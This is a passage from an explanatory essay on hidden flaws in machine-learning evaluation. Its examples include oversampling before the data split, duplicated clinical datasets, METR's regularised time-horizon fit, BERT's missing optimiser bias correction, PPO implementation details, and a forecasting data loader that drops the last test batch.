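Researchers have been slow to drop the original graphs. *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (2023) used only the filtered versions. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) lists both. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) acknowledges the leak but keeps the original graphs in its main table, because those splits are standard, and puts the filtered results in an appendix. There, the network GREAD scores 44.0% on the filtered Chameleon against 35.6% for GCN, so at least some models keep a lead without the duplicates.

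### Artificial examples made before the split

Some datasets have very few examples of one category, such as patients with a rare disease. Oversampling adds artificial ones. A popular method, SMOTE, picks a rare example, finds another one close to it, and creates a new example somewhere between the two. This is a legitimate way to help a model learn if the programmer splits the data first and adds artificial examples only to the training set. If the programmer oversamples first, near-copies of the same few examples can end up in both the training and test sets.

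In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this effect can be. They generated 10,000 random points of five numbers each and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.49 without oversampling, 0.48 with SMOTE after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE before the split. Balancing the two classes takes about 8,000 artificial positives, all on short lines between the 1,000 real ones, so the training set nearly always contains points very close to an artificial test point.

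The same team found this error in research on premature birth. A public dataset holds recordings of the womb's electrical activity from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Of 24 machine-learning studies that used it, 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Another eight had tested on a hand-picked portion of the data, and only three seemed sound. The other two had cut the recordings into segments, which can put pieces of one recording in both the training and test sets.

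Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of all 11 studies. Seven of the studies had reported an AUC, ranging from 0.89 to 0.99. For these seven, the team got AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 when it oversampled before splitting the data, and 0.47 to 0.62 when it oversampled after. The evidence is indirect, because the team wrote its own versions and had to fill in missing details. However, it chose those details as favourably as it could and still came close to the published scores only when it oversampled before splitting. Correct oversampling helped a little, raising the AUC of the 11 methods by 0.02 to 0.11.

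Readers can sometimes detect this error from published scores alone. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, check whether any whole numbers of right and wrong answers could have produced the reported scores. Sensitivity is the share of early births that a model catches. If a model is scored once on each of the 38 real cases, catching 36 gives 0.947 and catching 37 gives 0.974, so a reported 0.96 is impossible. Either the figure is wrong or the test set was not the one described, perhaps because it contained artificial births. A paper that passes this check can still contain the error.

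The most extreme example is a June 2023 paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Researchers at Princeton University found that its data came from 33 listeners and 24 songs, with three measurements per song, averaged over the listeners. These 24 examples had been turned into 10,000 artificial ones, more than 400 per song, before being split into training and test sets, so every song was almost certain to appear in both. The Princeton team could reach 100% accuracy with the artificial data, but did little better than chance after correcting the order.

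### Repeats within the test set

If a test item appears several times, its result counts several times. Allamanis gives a formula for this with the same form as the one for leakage, except that the duplicated share is now the surplus copies within the test set. Suppose a test has 100 questions, but only 80 are distinct because one appears 21 times. A model that gets 60 of the 80 right has an accuracy of 75% on distinct questions. If the repeated question is among the 60, the observed accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100, or 80%. If not, it is 60%.

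Repeats like these can raise or lower a score, so they are less likely than cross-split duplicates to inflate it. In Allamanis's experiment with the simple neural network, adding them back to the test set made little difference on average. The effect would be larger in a benchmark with a few very large groups of copies.

### Repeated patients in clinical data

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two tables of patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload a dataset. The tables contained thousands of duplicated patient records and suspiciously few missing values, according to *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* on Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retracted research. Gibson and colleagues found no information on when, where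 or how anyone had collected the records. They also found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the tables, and three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice.

A third dataset contained photographs of supposed stroke patients. Its creator said the 1,024 images showed different patients. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked with Gibson, found Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and other celebrities in it more than once, often in copies of the same picture. Many of the other people had Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes the face droop. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the images to train a model for detecting strokes.

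With a random split, repeated patients and pictures would leak into the test set, as the traffic signs did. Nobody seems to have measured how much they inflated these models' scores, and the possibility that the records are invented may be a bigger problem. If they are, a model's accuracy on them does not show how well it would work on real patients, even with every duplicate removed. Identical rows in a table are weaker evidence of copying than identical photographs, because two real patients can have the same age, sex and rounded measurements.

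One paper's author defended it by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. Kaggle said that synthetic data are legitimate on its site but meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medicine. By July, seven articles based on the two tables had been retracted, according to QUT (2026), Gibson and Barnett's university. The journal also retracted the paper on stroke photographs. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reported that Kaggle removed the photographs only after a dental journal complained that it held the copyright to some of them. The stroke table was still online then.

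### Should duplicates count if they also occur in real use?

Programmers copy code, and a car's camera can record the same sign twice, so one could argue that a test set without duplicates is artificially hard. This argument doesn't apply to the studies that oversampled, because the patients SMOTE generates are synthetic and would never appear in a hospital. It doesn't do much to justify the duplicates in Squirrel and Chameleon either, if the extra nodes came from a fault in the data collection.

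The argument for keeping duplicates in test data is stronger for program code, and Allamanis accepts part of it. Test data should resemble the code a tool will be used on, so whether to keep duplicates depends on the tool. Someone who wants to reuse a file will paste it in whole, so a program that suggests the next word as they type will rarely be used on copied code. A tool that restores readable names to scrambled code will often be used on copies of popular libraries, so its test data should include duplicates. JsNice, whose accuracy fell from 55% to 34% without duplicates, predicts variable names in code that may be scrambled. Allamanis treats duplicates as unrealistic for that task too, but the lower figure may understate JsNice's accuracy for some users.

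Even where duplicates belong in the test, their share should match real use, but in a benchmark that share usually depends on how the data happened to be collected. Researchers can avoid guessing the right share by reporting accuracy on unseen and duplicated items separately, as Platonov and colleagues did for GraphSAGE. Readers can then put their own value of d into the formula. Of the two traffic-sign networks, a reader who expects 30% of signs to be familiar should choose the large one, and a reader who expects 10% should choose the small one.

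## How can an unexplained constant or default setting change a result?

The code for an experiment contains many numbers that the paper may not mention. A hard-coded constant is a number written into the code that a user cannot set. A default setting is a value that a software library uses when the programmer gives none. Either can change a result even if the data contain no duplicates and the scoring is fair. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, removed the effect of one such number from its best-known chart.

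### An extra term in METR's time horizon

The chart shows AI systems' 50% time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention that the *New York Times* compared the chart's exponential growth to Moore's law, and that the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development.

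METR gives each AI 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. The AI usually tries each task eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

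METR intended to choose the h and β that maximise the log-likelihood, which is higher the more probability the curve gives to what actually happened:

log-likelihood = sum over tasks of w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

S is the share of successful attempts at a task. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a task from a family of 16 similar ones counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

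Until 3 March 2026, the code maximised something else:

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

The second term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians call this regularisation, and often add it deliberately to stop a curve from following the noise in a small dataset. Alexander Barry, a METR researcher who explained the error in a note on 20 March, said it wasn't a good idea here. Barry could see a case for pulling each AI's slope towards the average slope, but not towards zero. The current code still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes it too weak to matter.

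Barry doesn't say in the note who added the penalty or who noticed it. The name C may be a clue that it came from scikit-learn, a popular library for fitting such curves, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength. The library applies a penalty with C = 1 by default, so a programmer who wants the plain formula has to turn the penalty off. If METR used this library, somebody must have changed C from 1 to 10, which weakened the penalty but did not remove it.

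METR had also checked the setting once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, gives the formula for the curve without the penalty. But its sensitivity analysis varies a "regularization parameter" between 0.01 and 0.2, together with the task weights, and concludes that the trend is not sensitive to such choices. If that parameter is the inverse of C, the value in use was 0.1, near the middle of the range. The conclusion was probably right when METR published it, because the best AI in that paper had a time horizon of 110 minutes and the set contained many longer tasks.

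### Why a flatter curve moves the horizon

Starting from the slope that fits the data best, a small enough step towards zero reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the likelihood. The penalised fit therefore always has a shallower slope than the best-fitting one. The difference is smaller when the tasks provide more information about the slope, because the likelihood grows with the amount of data and the penalty doesn't.

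The penalty applies only to the slope, so the fit can still move the curve left or right. For any given slope, the best position makes the weighted number of predicted successes equal the weighted number of actual successes. So when the curve flattens, it tilts around a point somewhere among the tasks and keeps the same weighted average success rate.

It is easier to see what this does to h by using log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50% success. According to METR's formula, they fall by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length. Suppose the curve tilts around two-hour tasks. Then:

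doublings from two hours to the 50% horizon = log-odds at two hours / slope per doubling

An AI that succeeds at 75% of two-hour tasks has log-odds of 1.10 at that length. With a slope of 0.50 per doubling, its 50% horizon is 2.2 doublings above two hours. If the penalty shrinks the slope to 0.45, the horizon is 2.4 doublings above. An AI that succeeds at only 25% of two-hour tasks has log-odds of −1.10, so the flatter slope moves its horizon further below two hours. The table shows both cases and one in between. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the curve tilts around exactly the two-hour point, which a real curve doesn't do.

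| Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon, slope 0.50 | 50% horizon, slope 0.45 | 80% horizon, slope 0.50 | 80% horizon, slope 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (strong AI) | 9 h 10 min | 10 h 52 min (+18%) | 80 min | 77 min (−4%) |
| 50% (middling AI) | 2 h | 2 h (no change) | 17.6 min | 14.2 min (−19%) |
| 25% (weak AI) | 26 min | 22 min (−16%) | 3.8 min | 2.6 min (−32%) |

Barry describes this pattern. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs, lowered those of weak ones, and had less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons (the length of task an AI completes four times out of five), and by more for earlier AIs. The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, as METR (2026) had pointed out in January, so an error in the slope affects both.

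Occasional failures on very easy tasks can flatten an AI's curve in a similar way. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there sharply reduce the likelihood, and a shallower slope makes that reduction smaller. In the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Barry changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon.

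### The size of the error

Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 was the highest point on the chart at the time. AIgazine, a news site, reported Opus 4.6's horizon before the correction as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The corrected figure in Barry's note is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% less.

The correction is tiny compared with that interval, but the interval could not have revealed the error. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing new random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, and every fit included the penalty. The interval measures how much the answer depends on which tasks METR happened to use, and a mistaken formula would not have made it wider.

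Barry also tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, to see how far they would move the estimates.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent AIs |
| Use a different formula for the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent AIs |
| Leave out the 15% of tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% either way for others |
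| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent AIs |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest AIs, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Use a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

The penalty was therefore one of the smaller influences on the number, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters most. But most of the changes in the table lower recent estimates, so they don't cancel out. The penalty also raised the newest points on the chart and lowered the oldest, which made progress look slightly faster. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published before the correction, estimated that horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, so the error exaggerated the best AIs' horizons by at most about six weeks of progress.

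To check which curves predict best, Barry then left out one family of tasks for each AI, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the AI's results on the missing family. The curves with and without the penalty did about equally well. This standard way to compare statistical models would not have exposed the mistake.

The best-performing curve gives every AI the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate slopes, on all but one of 12 measures of prediction. With a shared slope, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours. The corrected code now matches METR's description, but a better estimate would probably be lower still. Nguyen and Fithian also drop the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AIs, so an AI can move through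 that range on the chart without improving much.

In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, two METR staff members say the penalty had little effect while there were plenty of tasks near an AI's limit, but began to matter when the best AIs could do nearly every task in the set. Their lesson from the error was to "always look at your data on a graph." That's good advice, though a slope 10% too shallow would be hard to spot among scattered points. Rerunning the 2025 sensitivity check on each new AI might have worked better, especially if it had included a run without the penalty.

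### The missing correction in BERT's optimiser

METR's code contained a term that should not have been there, whereas the code for BERT, the language model that gzip supposedly beat, was missing one. Devlin, Chang and colleagues wrote in the 2019 paper introducing BERT that they trained it with Adam, a standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), but their code left out Adam's bias correction step.

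At each step, Adam calculates the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m = 0.9 × (previous m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × (previous v) + 0.001 × g²

It then changes each weight by an amount proportional to m / √v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step, m is a tenth of the gradient and v is a thousandth of its square. Bias correction fixes this by dividing m by (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v by (1 − 0.999ᵗ) at step t.

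Without the correction, m and v are both too small, but v is much further off. Since v is in the denominator, the changes to the weights come out too large, by a factor of

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

| Step | Size of the change relative to correct Adam |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 6.6 times |
| 100 | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times |
| 10,000 | 1.0 times |

The missing correction hardly mattered in BERT's original training, which lasted a million steps. During the first 10,000, the code gradually raised the learning rate (which sets the overall size of the changes) from zero, and by the time it reached its full value, the missing correction made no difference.

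Most people who use BERT, though, fine-tune the trained model, which means training it a little more on a small labelled dataset of their own. With 1,000 examples, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, fine-tuning takes 94 steps, and every step is more than three times too large. If the learning rate rises over the first tenth of the steps, as is common, it reaches its full value at about step 9, just before the error peaks.

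Researchers knew that fine-tuning BERT on small datasets was unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it hundreds of times on each of several datasets, changing only the random seeds, and got widely different scores. Some of this variation looked like chance.

In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2021), Zhang, Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability of BERT fine-tuning to an optimiser that lacked bias correction. This version had spread from BERT's official implementation to several popular libraries. They fine-tuned BERT 50 times on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Restoring it raised the average score and reduced the differences between runs, and five or ten runs were then enough to get a good result reliably. They also found that fine-tuning is unstable because the last layers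 of BERT don't transfer well to some new tasks and because people usually stop training too early. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, also recommend bias correction, along with small learning rates and longer training.

Repeated runs would have shown only a large spread of scores, which a researcher could easily have put down to the method. The uncorrected optimiser also made BERT a weaker baseline on small datasets, which made it easier for any new technique that promised steadier fine-tuning to beat.

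The omission was publicly documented. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used library of language models explained that its optimiser had a bias correction setting, on by default, and advised people to switch it off to reproduce the behaviour of BERT's original code. This helped anyone trying to match a published score, but it also gave people a reason to keep the fault.

### PPO and TRPO

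In the METR and BERT cases, a specific line of code is wrong. It is harder to say what went wrong when one method has many sensible implementation details that its rival lacks.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its policy is the network that chooses its actions. Large changes to the policy can ruin its performance, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), a 2015 method, limits how far the policy may move in each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this limit with a simpler technique called clipping. It divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes any benefit from moving this ratio further outside a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. PPO got higher rewards than TRPO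 on most of the simulated robots its inventors tried, and the natural explanation was that clipping worked better.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested that explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They listed nine details of PPO's code that the original PPO paper left out or mentioned only in passing. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, limits them to a fixed range such as −5 to 5, sets the starting weights in a particular way, and lowers the learning rate during training.

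They began with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. They trained PPO agents with all 16 combinations of four of the details switched on or off. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, so that none lost because of an unsuitable learning rate. The best results needed three of the four details: reward scaling, the special starting weights and the falling learning rate.

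They then ran both methods with and without the details to separate the effect of the details from that of the algorithm. The table shows the average reward on three simulated robots, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,790 | 2,040 | 590 |
| PPO without the details | 2,740 | 2,140 | 670 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,470 | 1,030 |
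| PPO with the details | 3,290 | 2,510 | 810 |

PPO as released scores higher than plain TRPO by about 500 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither method uses the implementation details, their scores are nearly level. When both use them, PPO is ahead by 240 on Walker2d, about level on Hopper, and behind by 220 on Humanoid. Adding the details to TRPO raised its score on every robot, by up to 440 points. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details accounted for most of PPO's advantage. The comparison covers only three robots in one simulator, but the results strongly suggest that clipping was not the main cause.

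The comparison between PPO and plain TRPO is a form of the deflated baseline. People drew the wrong conclusion from it, although plain TRPO was not faulty and each of PPO's details was reasonable to try.

Some of these details may not help. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents to test over 50 such choices. They found that the starting weights of the policy mattered a great deal. They also found that a second kind of clipping, which PPO's code applies to the agent's estimates of future reward, made performance worse. Programmers had been copying this clipping along with the other details on Engstrom's list.

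More recent work suggests that the problem persists in language models, which developers now train to reason with PPO and related methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined one of these methods, GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO scores each answer and averages the resulting signal over the answer's tokens (words and pieces of words). Each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a hundredth of the penalty, and each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 gets a thousandth. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in several open-source versions of PPO for language models, although PPO's formula does not call for it. Dividing by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length removed the bias. The error is easy to make because most programmers would take an average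 by habit.

### Wrong, undocumented or tuned on the test set

A reader who finds an unexplained number in somebody's code could be looking at three different things.

The constant may be wrong, in the sense that the code doesn't compute what its author intended. METR's C = 10 is an example, since METR meant to maximise the likelihood and the code maximised something else. Researchers can settle such a case without debating which value is preferable, by correcting the number and reporting how much the result changes.

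A constant may be defensible but undocumented. Cutting off rewards at 5 or 10 is reasonable, but a reader who builds PPO from the paper won't know to do either. The code has no error to correct, so the author should report the number, and a fair comparison should give the other methods the same benefit, as Engstrom and colleagues did for TRPO. Some copies of GRU4Rec, a program that recommends products, create the opposite problem by hard-coding settings that users of the original can adjust. Even the batch size, which seems to affect only speed, can change which test examples get a score.

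Or the author may have tuned the constant on the test set, trying several values and keeping the one with the best test score. This is leakage, and the constant may look ordinary. Suppose the traffic-sign team tries 20 values of a setting that has no effect, and its network's true accuracy is 80%. On 2,000 test photographs, chance alone moves each score by about 0.9 points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would be about 1.7 points too high on average. In practice, every version is tested on the same photographs, so the scores would vary less independently and the gain would be smaller, but still enough to win a close comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave their baselines this advantage in the gzip paper.

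Code usually doesn't show how a constant was chosen. A learning rate of 0.0003 looks the same whether the author tuned it on a validation set, tuned it on the test set, or copied it from a friend. Testing on a new test set can help, because a constant tuned on the old one loses its unfair advantage, while a defensible one should do about as well as before. But scores can also fall because the new examples are harder, so the comparison needs several methods, including some whose settings nobody tuned on the old test set.

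A constant can also start to distort results without anyone editing it. BERT's optimiser was defensible for a training run of a million steps but wrong for one of 94 steps. METR's penalty did little harm until AIs became too capable for the tasks. And if one team tunes a setting on a benchmark's test set and a library adopts it as a default, another team that uses the library on that benchmark can benefit from the leak without ever looking at the test set.

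## How do preprocessing and scoring code change results?

The faults in METR's chart and BERT's optimiser affected how a program fitted its parameters to data. Errors can also occur in the code that prepares data, selects test examples and scores answers. The gzip team's rule for ties was one such error. Another was in time-series forecasting code that many researchers copied, which left out part of the test set.

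### The dropped last batch

A forecasting model reads a stretch of past measurements, called the look-back window, and predicts the next stretch, called the horizon. One popular benchmark, ETTh2, contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and its test data cover 2,880 hours. The code makes test examples by sliding along the series one hour at a time. A horizon of 336 hours gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 examples.

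The code scores these examples in batches, and the last batch is usually incomplete. With a batch size of 128, there are 19 full batches and 113 examples left over. The data loader, which supplies the batches, has a setting that discards the leftovers. This does little harm in training, because the loader normally shuffles the examples and discards different ones on each pass. In testing, the examples stay in order, so the loader always discards the latest ones, and how many it discards depends on the batch size.

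Suppose a test set has ten examples. Model A has an error of 0.2 on the first eight and 1.0 on the last two, while Model B has an error of 0.3 on all ten. B has the lower average error, 0.30 against 0.36. If the data loader drops incomplete batches, a batch size of four discards the last two examples, and A then has the lower average, 0.20 against 0.30. A batch size of five discards nothing, so B still has the lower average.

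Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens with real models in *TFB*, a benchmark for comparing forecasting methods. With the setting switched on, they tested two transformers, PatchTST and FEDformer, and a much simpler linear model, DLinear, on ETTh2. The table gives their errors, so lower is better. The second column is the remainder for a horizon of 336 hours.

| Batch size | Examples discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
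|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Every model seems to improve as the batch size grows, from 9% for FEDformer to 17% for PatchTST. The error changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. FEDformer is best when the loader discards nothing, but PatchTST overtakes it once the loader discards 49 examples, less than 2% of the test set.

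The table also shows roughly how the models did on the discarded examples, assuming that the scores are for the 336-hour horizon and that the batch size affected only the scoring. With a batch size of 128, PatchTST's average error was 0.375 on the 2,432 examples that were scored, so its error on the other 113 must have been about 1.40 to bring the overall average up to 0.4203. By the same calculation, FEDformer's was about 0.84. The end of the series was evidently much harder to predict, and FEDformer predicted it better than PatchTST did. Discarding 113 examples at random would have hardly changed the scores.

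### Which results were corrected

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) traces the faulty setting to the code for Informer, a 2021 transformer that many later projects built on. The setting may have survived because it prevented a crash. Some of the testing code stacked the predictions from all batches into one block, which fails if the last batch is smaller than the others. A programmer who removed the setting would have seen an error message and might well have restored it.

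The team that built FITS, a very small forecasting model, documented the bug in its public code, fixed it, and reran the older models used for comparison. *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an even smaller model and reports results from before and after the fix. A copy of the *SparseTSF* GitHub page dates the fix to July 2024. The table shows the mean squared errors on ETTh2.

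| Horizon (hours) | SparseTSF, before | FITS, before | SparseTSF, after | FITS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.267 | 0.274 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| 192 | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| 336 | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| 720 | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.383 | 0.378 |

SparseTSF had the lowest error at all four horizons before the fix, and FITS did afterwards. At 96 hours, SparseTSF fell to fourth, behind FITS, PatchTST and DLinear. Other changes may also have affected the ranking, because Lin and colleagues reran FITS with different settings and the other models' scores came from the FITS team's reruns. But SparseTSF's own error rose by 15% at the 336-hour horizon.

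On ETTh1, a related dataset, SparseTSF's errors also rose, but it still ranked first at every horizon. On two much larger datasets, covering electricity use and road traffic, its errors rose by a few per cent at most. Lin and colleagues wrote that the corrected results agree with their original conclusions. That seems fair for the claim that a model with under 1,000 parameters can compete with far larger ones, but not for the claim that SparseTSF was the best on ETTh2.

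Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 forecasting projects in September 2026. Nine, including DLinear, FITS and SparseTSF, now score every test example. Six still discard the last test batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch and RLinear, whose code is older than the bug report. The remaining project, S-Mamba, has the same faulty setting but tests one example at a time, so it discards none.

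Amplifier's last code update was in March 2026, about two years after the problem became public. The xPatch team knowingly keeps the fault so that its scores match published baselines, though it also points readers to results without it. BERT's users had the same reason to keep a faulty optimiser. Scores from these six projects don't belong in the same table as corrected ones, but a reader who sees two mean squared errors on ETTh2 can't tell which is which.

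### How easily the forecasting rankings change

Forecasting papers also differ in choices that are not errors, so fixing the loader does not settle which method is best. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five leading models on 14 datasets, tuning each model in the same way with 40 trials per search. The papers that introduced the more recent of these models had typically reported wins in most of their comparisons, but Brigato and colleagues found that none of the five was consistently the best.

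Brigato and colleagues then tested how easily someone could make a model rank first. Forecasting papers usually average the errors over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. On six datasets, they left out one horizon at a time. The table shows the mean squared errors for four of the models.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
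| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

DLinear is last in three rows and first in the other. The choice of datasets matters too. Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an average error of 0.57, against 0.71 for the next best model. Without MotorImagery, a dataset on which it did unusually well, its lead shrank to about 0.01. The iTransformer paper had averaged the model's results on four similar electricity transformer datasets, including ETTh1 and ETTh2, into one. Brigato and colleagues calculate that this raised the model's share of wins from 33% to 71%.

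These experiments show that the rankings are fragile, but they don't show that anyone chose the datasets or horizons to get a particular result. Some of the fragility comes from averaging raw errors. MotorImagery has far larger errors than most of the other datasets, so it dominates the average. Brigato and colleagues recommend comparing ranks with a statistical test instead. Their own hybrid model, iPatch, had the best average rank over the 14 datasets, but they found that the differences among the six models were easily explained by chance (p = 0.95). *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reached the same conclusion.

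*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) examined differences between models that a reader often can't find without opening the code. One is whether a model has some separate parameters for each series. In a dataset with 321 electricity customers, these parameters let a model learn something about each customer, whereas a fully shared model treats them all alike. TimeMixer's code includes such parameters in a step that rescales the data, and iTransformer's doesn't. Moretti and colleagues ran both models with and without them on the electricity data, forecasting 96 hours ahead.

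| Setup | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| As the original code has them | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Both with numbers for each series | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| Neither with numbers for each series | 0.180 | 0.154 |

TimeMixer wins only in the first row. Its advantage came from the extra numbers, which a researcher could add to almost any model. A paper that compared the two original versions would probably credit TimeMixer's architecture instead. On the road-traffic data, though, all four models Moretti and colleagues tested did as well or better without the extra numbers.

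Another hidden difference is whether the model receives the hour and date as inputs. iTransformer's original code includes them, and PatchTST's doesn't. On a dataset of solar power stations, iTransformer scores 0.197 and PatchTST 0.225 (lower is better) when each runs in its original form. With the hour and date added, PatchTST scores 0.196, which ties iTransformer. Moretti and colleagues found that simple networks did about as well as the leading models once they had the same inputs and configuration. They recommend that authors publish a short form listing such choices and copy older results into a new table only if the setups are identical.

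The length of the look-back window also affects results. According to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025), most methods are compared with a window of 96 steps. Giving every model the same window may favour some of them. Road traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which a 96-hour window can't cover. On the road traffic dataset, Ait Yahia and colleagues found that the error of CycleNet, another small model, fell from 0.486 to 0.406 when the window grew from 96 to 720 hours. This drop is larger than many of the gaps between rival models. But a longer window isn't always better, and on ETTh1 CycleNet did best with 336 hours.

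DLinear performs worse with short input windows, as its developers had warned. Brigato and colleagues cut its error on a weather dataset from 0.198 to 0.168 by tuning it, including the window length. Papers that limited its window to 96 steps to make comparisons fair were comparing their models with a weakened baseline.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) used one company's marketplace data instead of a standard benchmark. They kept the data and methods fixed and changed one evaluation choice at a time. They argue that the winner often depends on the benchmark rather than the methods.

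### ROUGE and its packages

In forecasting, everyone at least computes the mean squared error the same way. Researchers who work on summarising text can't assume that about their main metric. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, measures how many words a program's summary shares with one that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. It is usually reported as

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

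Suppose the reference is "the police arrested two men" and the program writes "police arrest two men on Friday". The two texts share three words and have eleven in total, so the ROUGE score is 2 × 3/11, or 0.55. If the code turns on stemming, which strips the endings from words, "arrest" and "arrested" also match and the score rises to 2 × 4/11, or 0.73. Other versions of ROUGE count pairs of words, or look for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The longest-sequence score also depends on whether the code splits the summary into sentences first.

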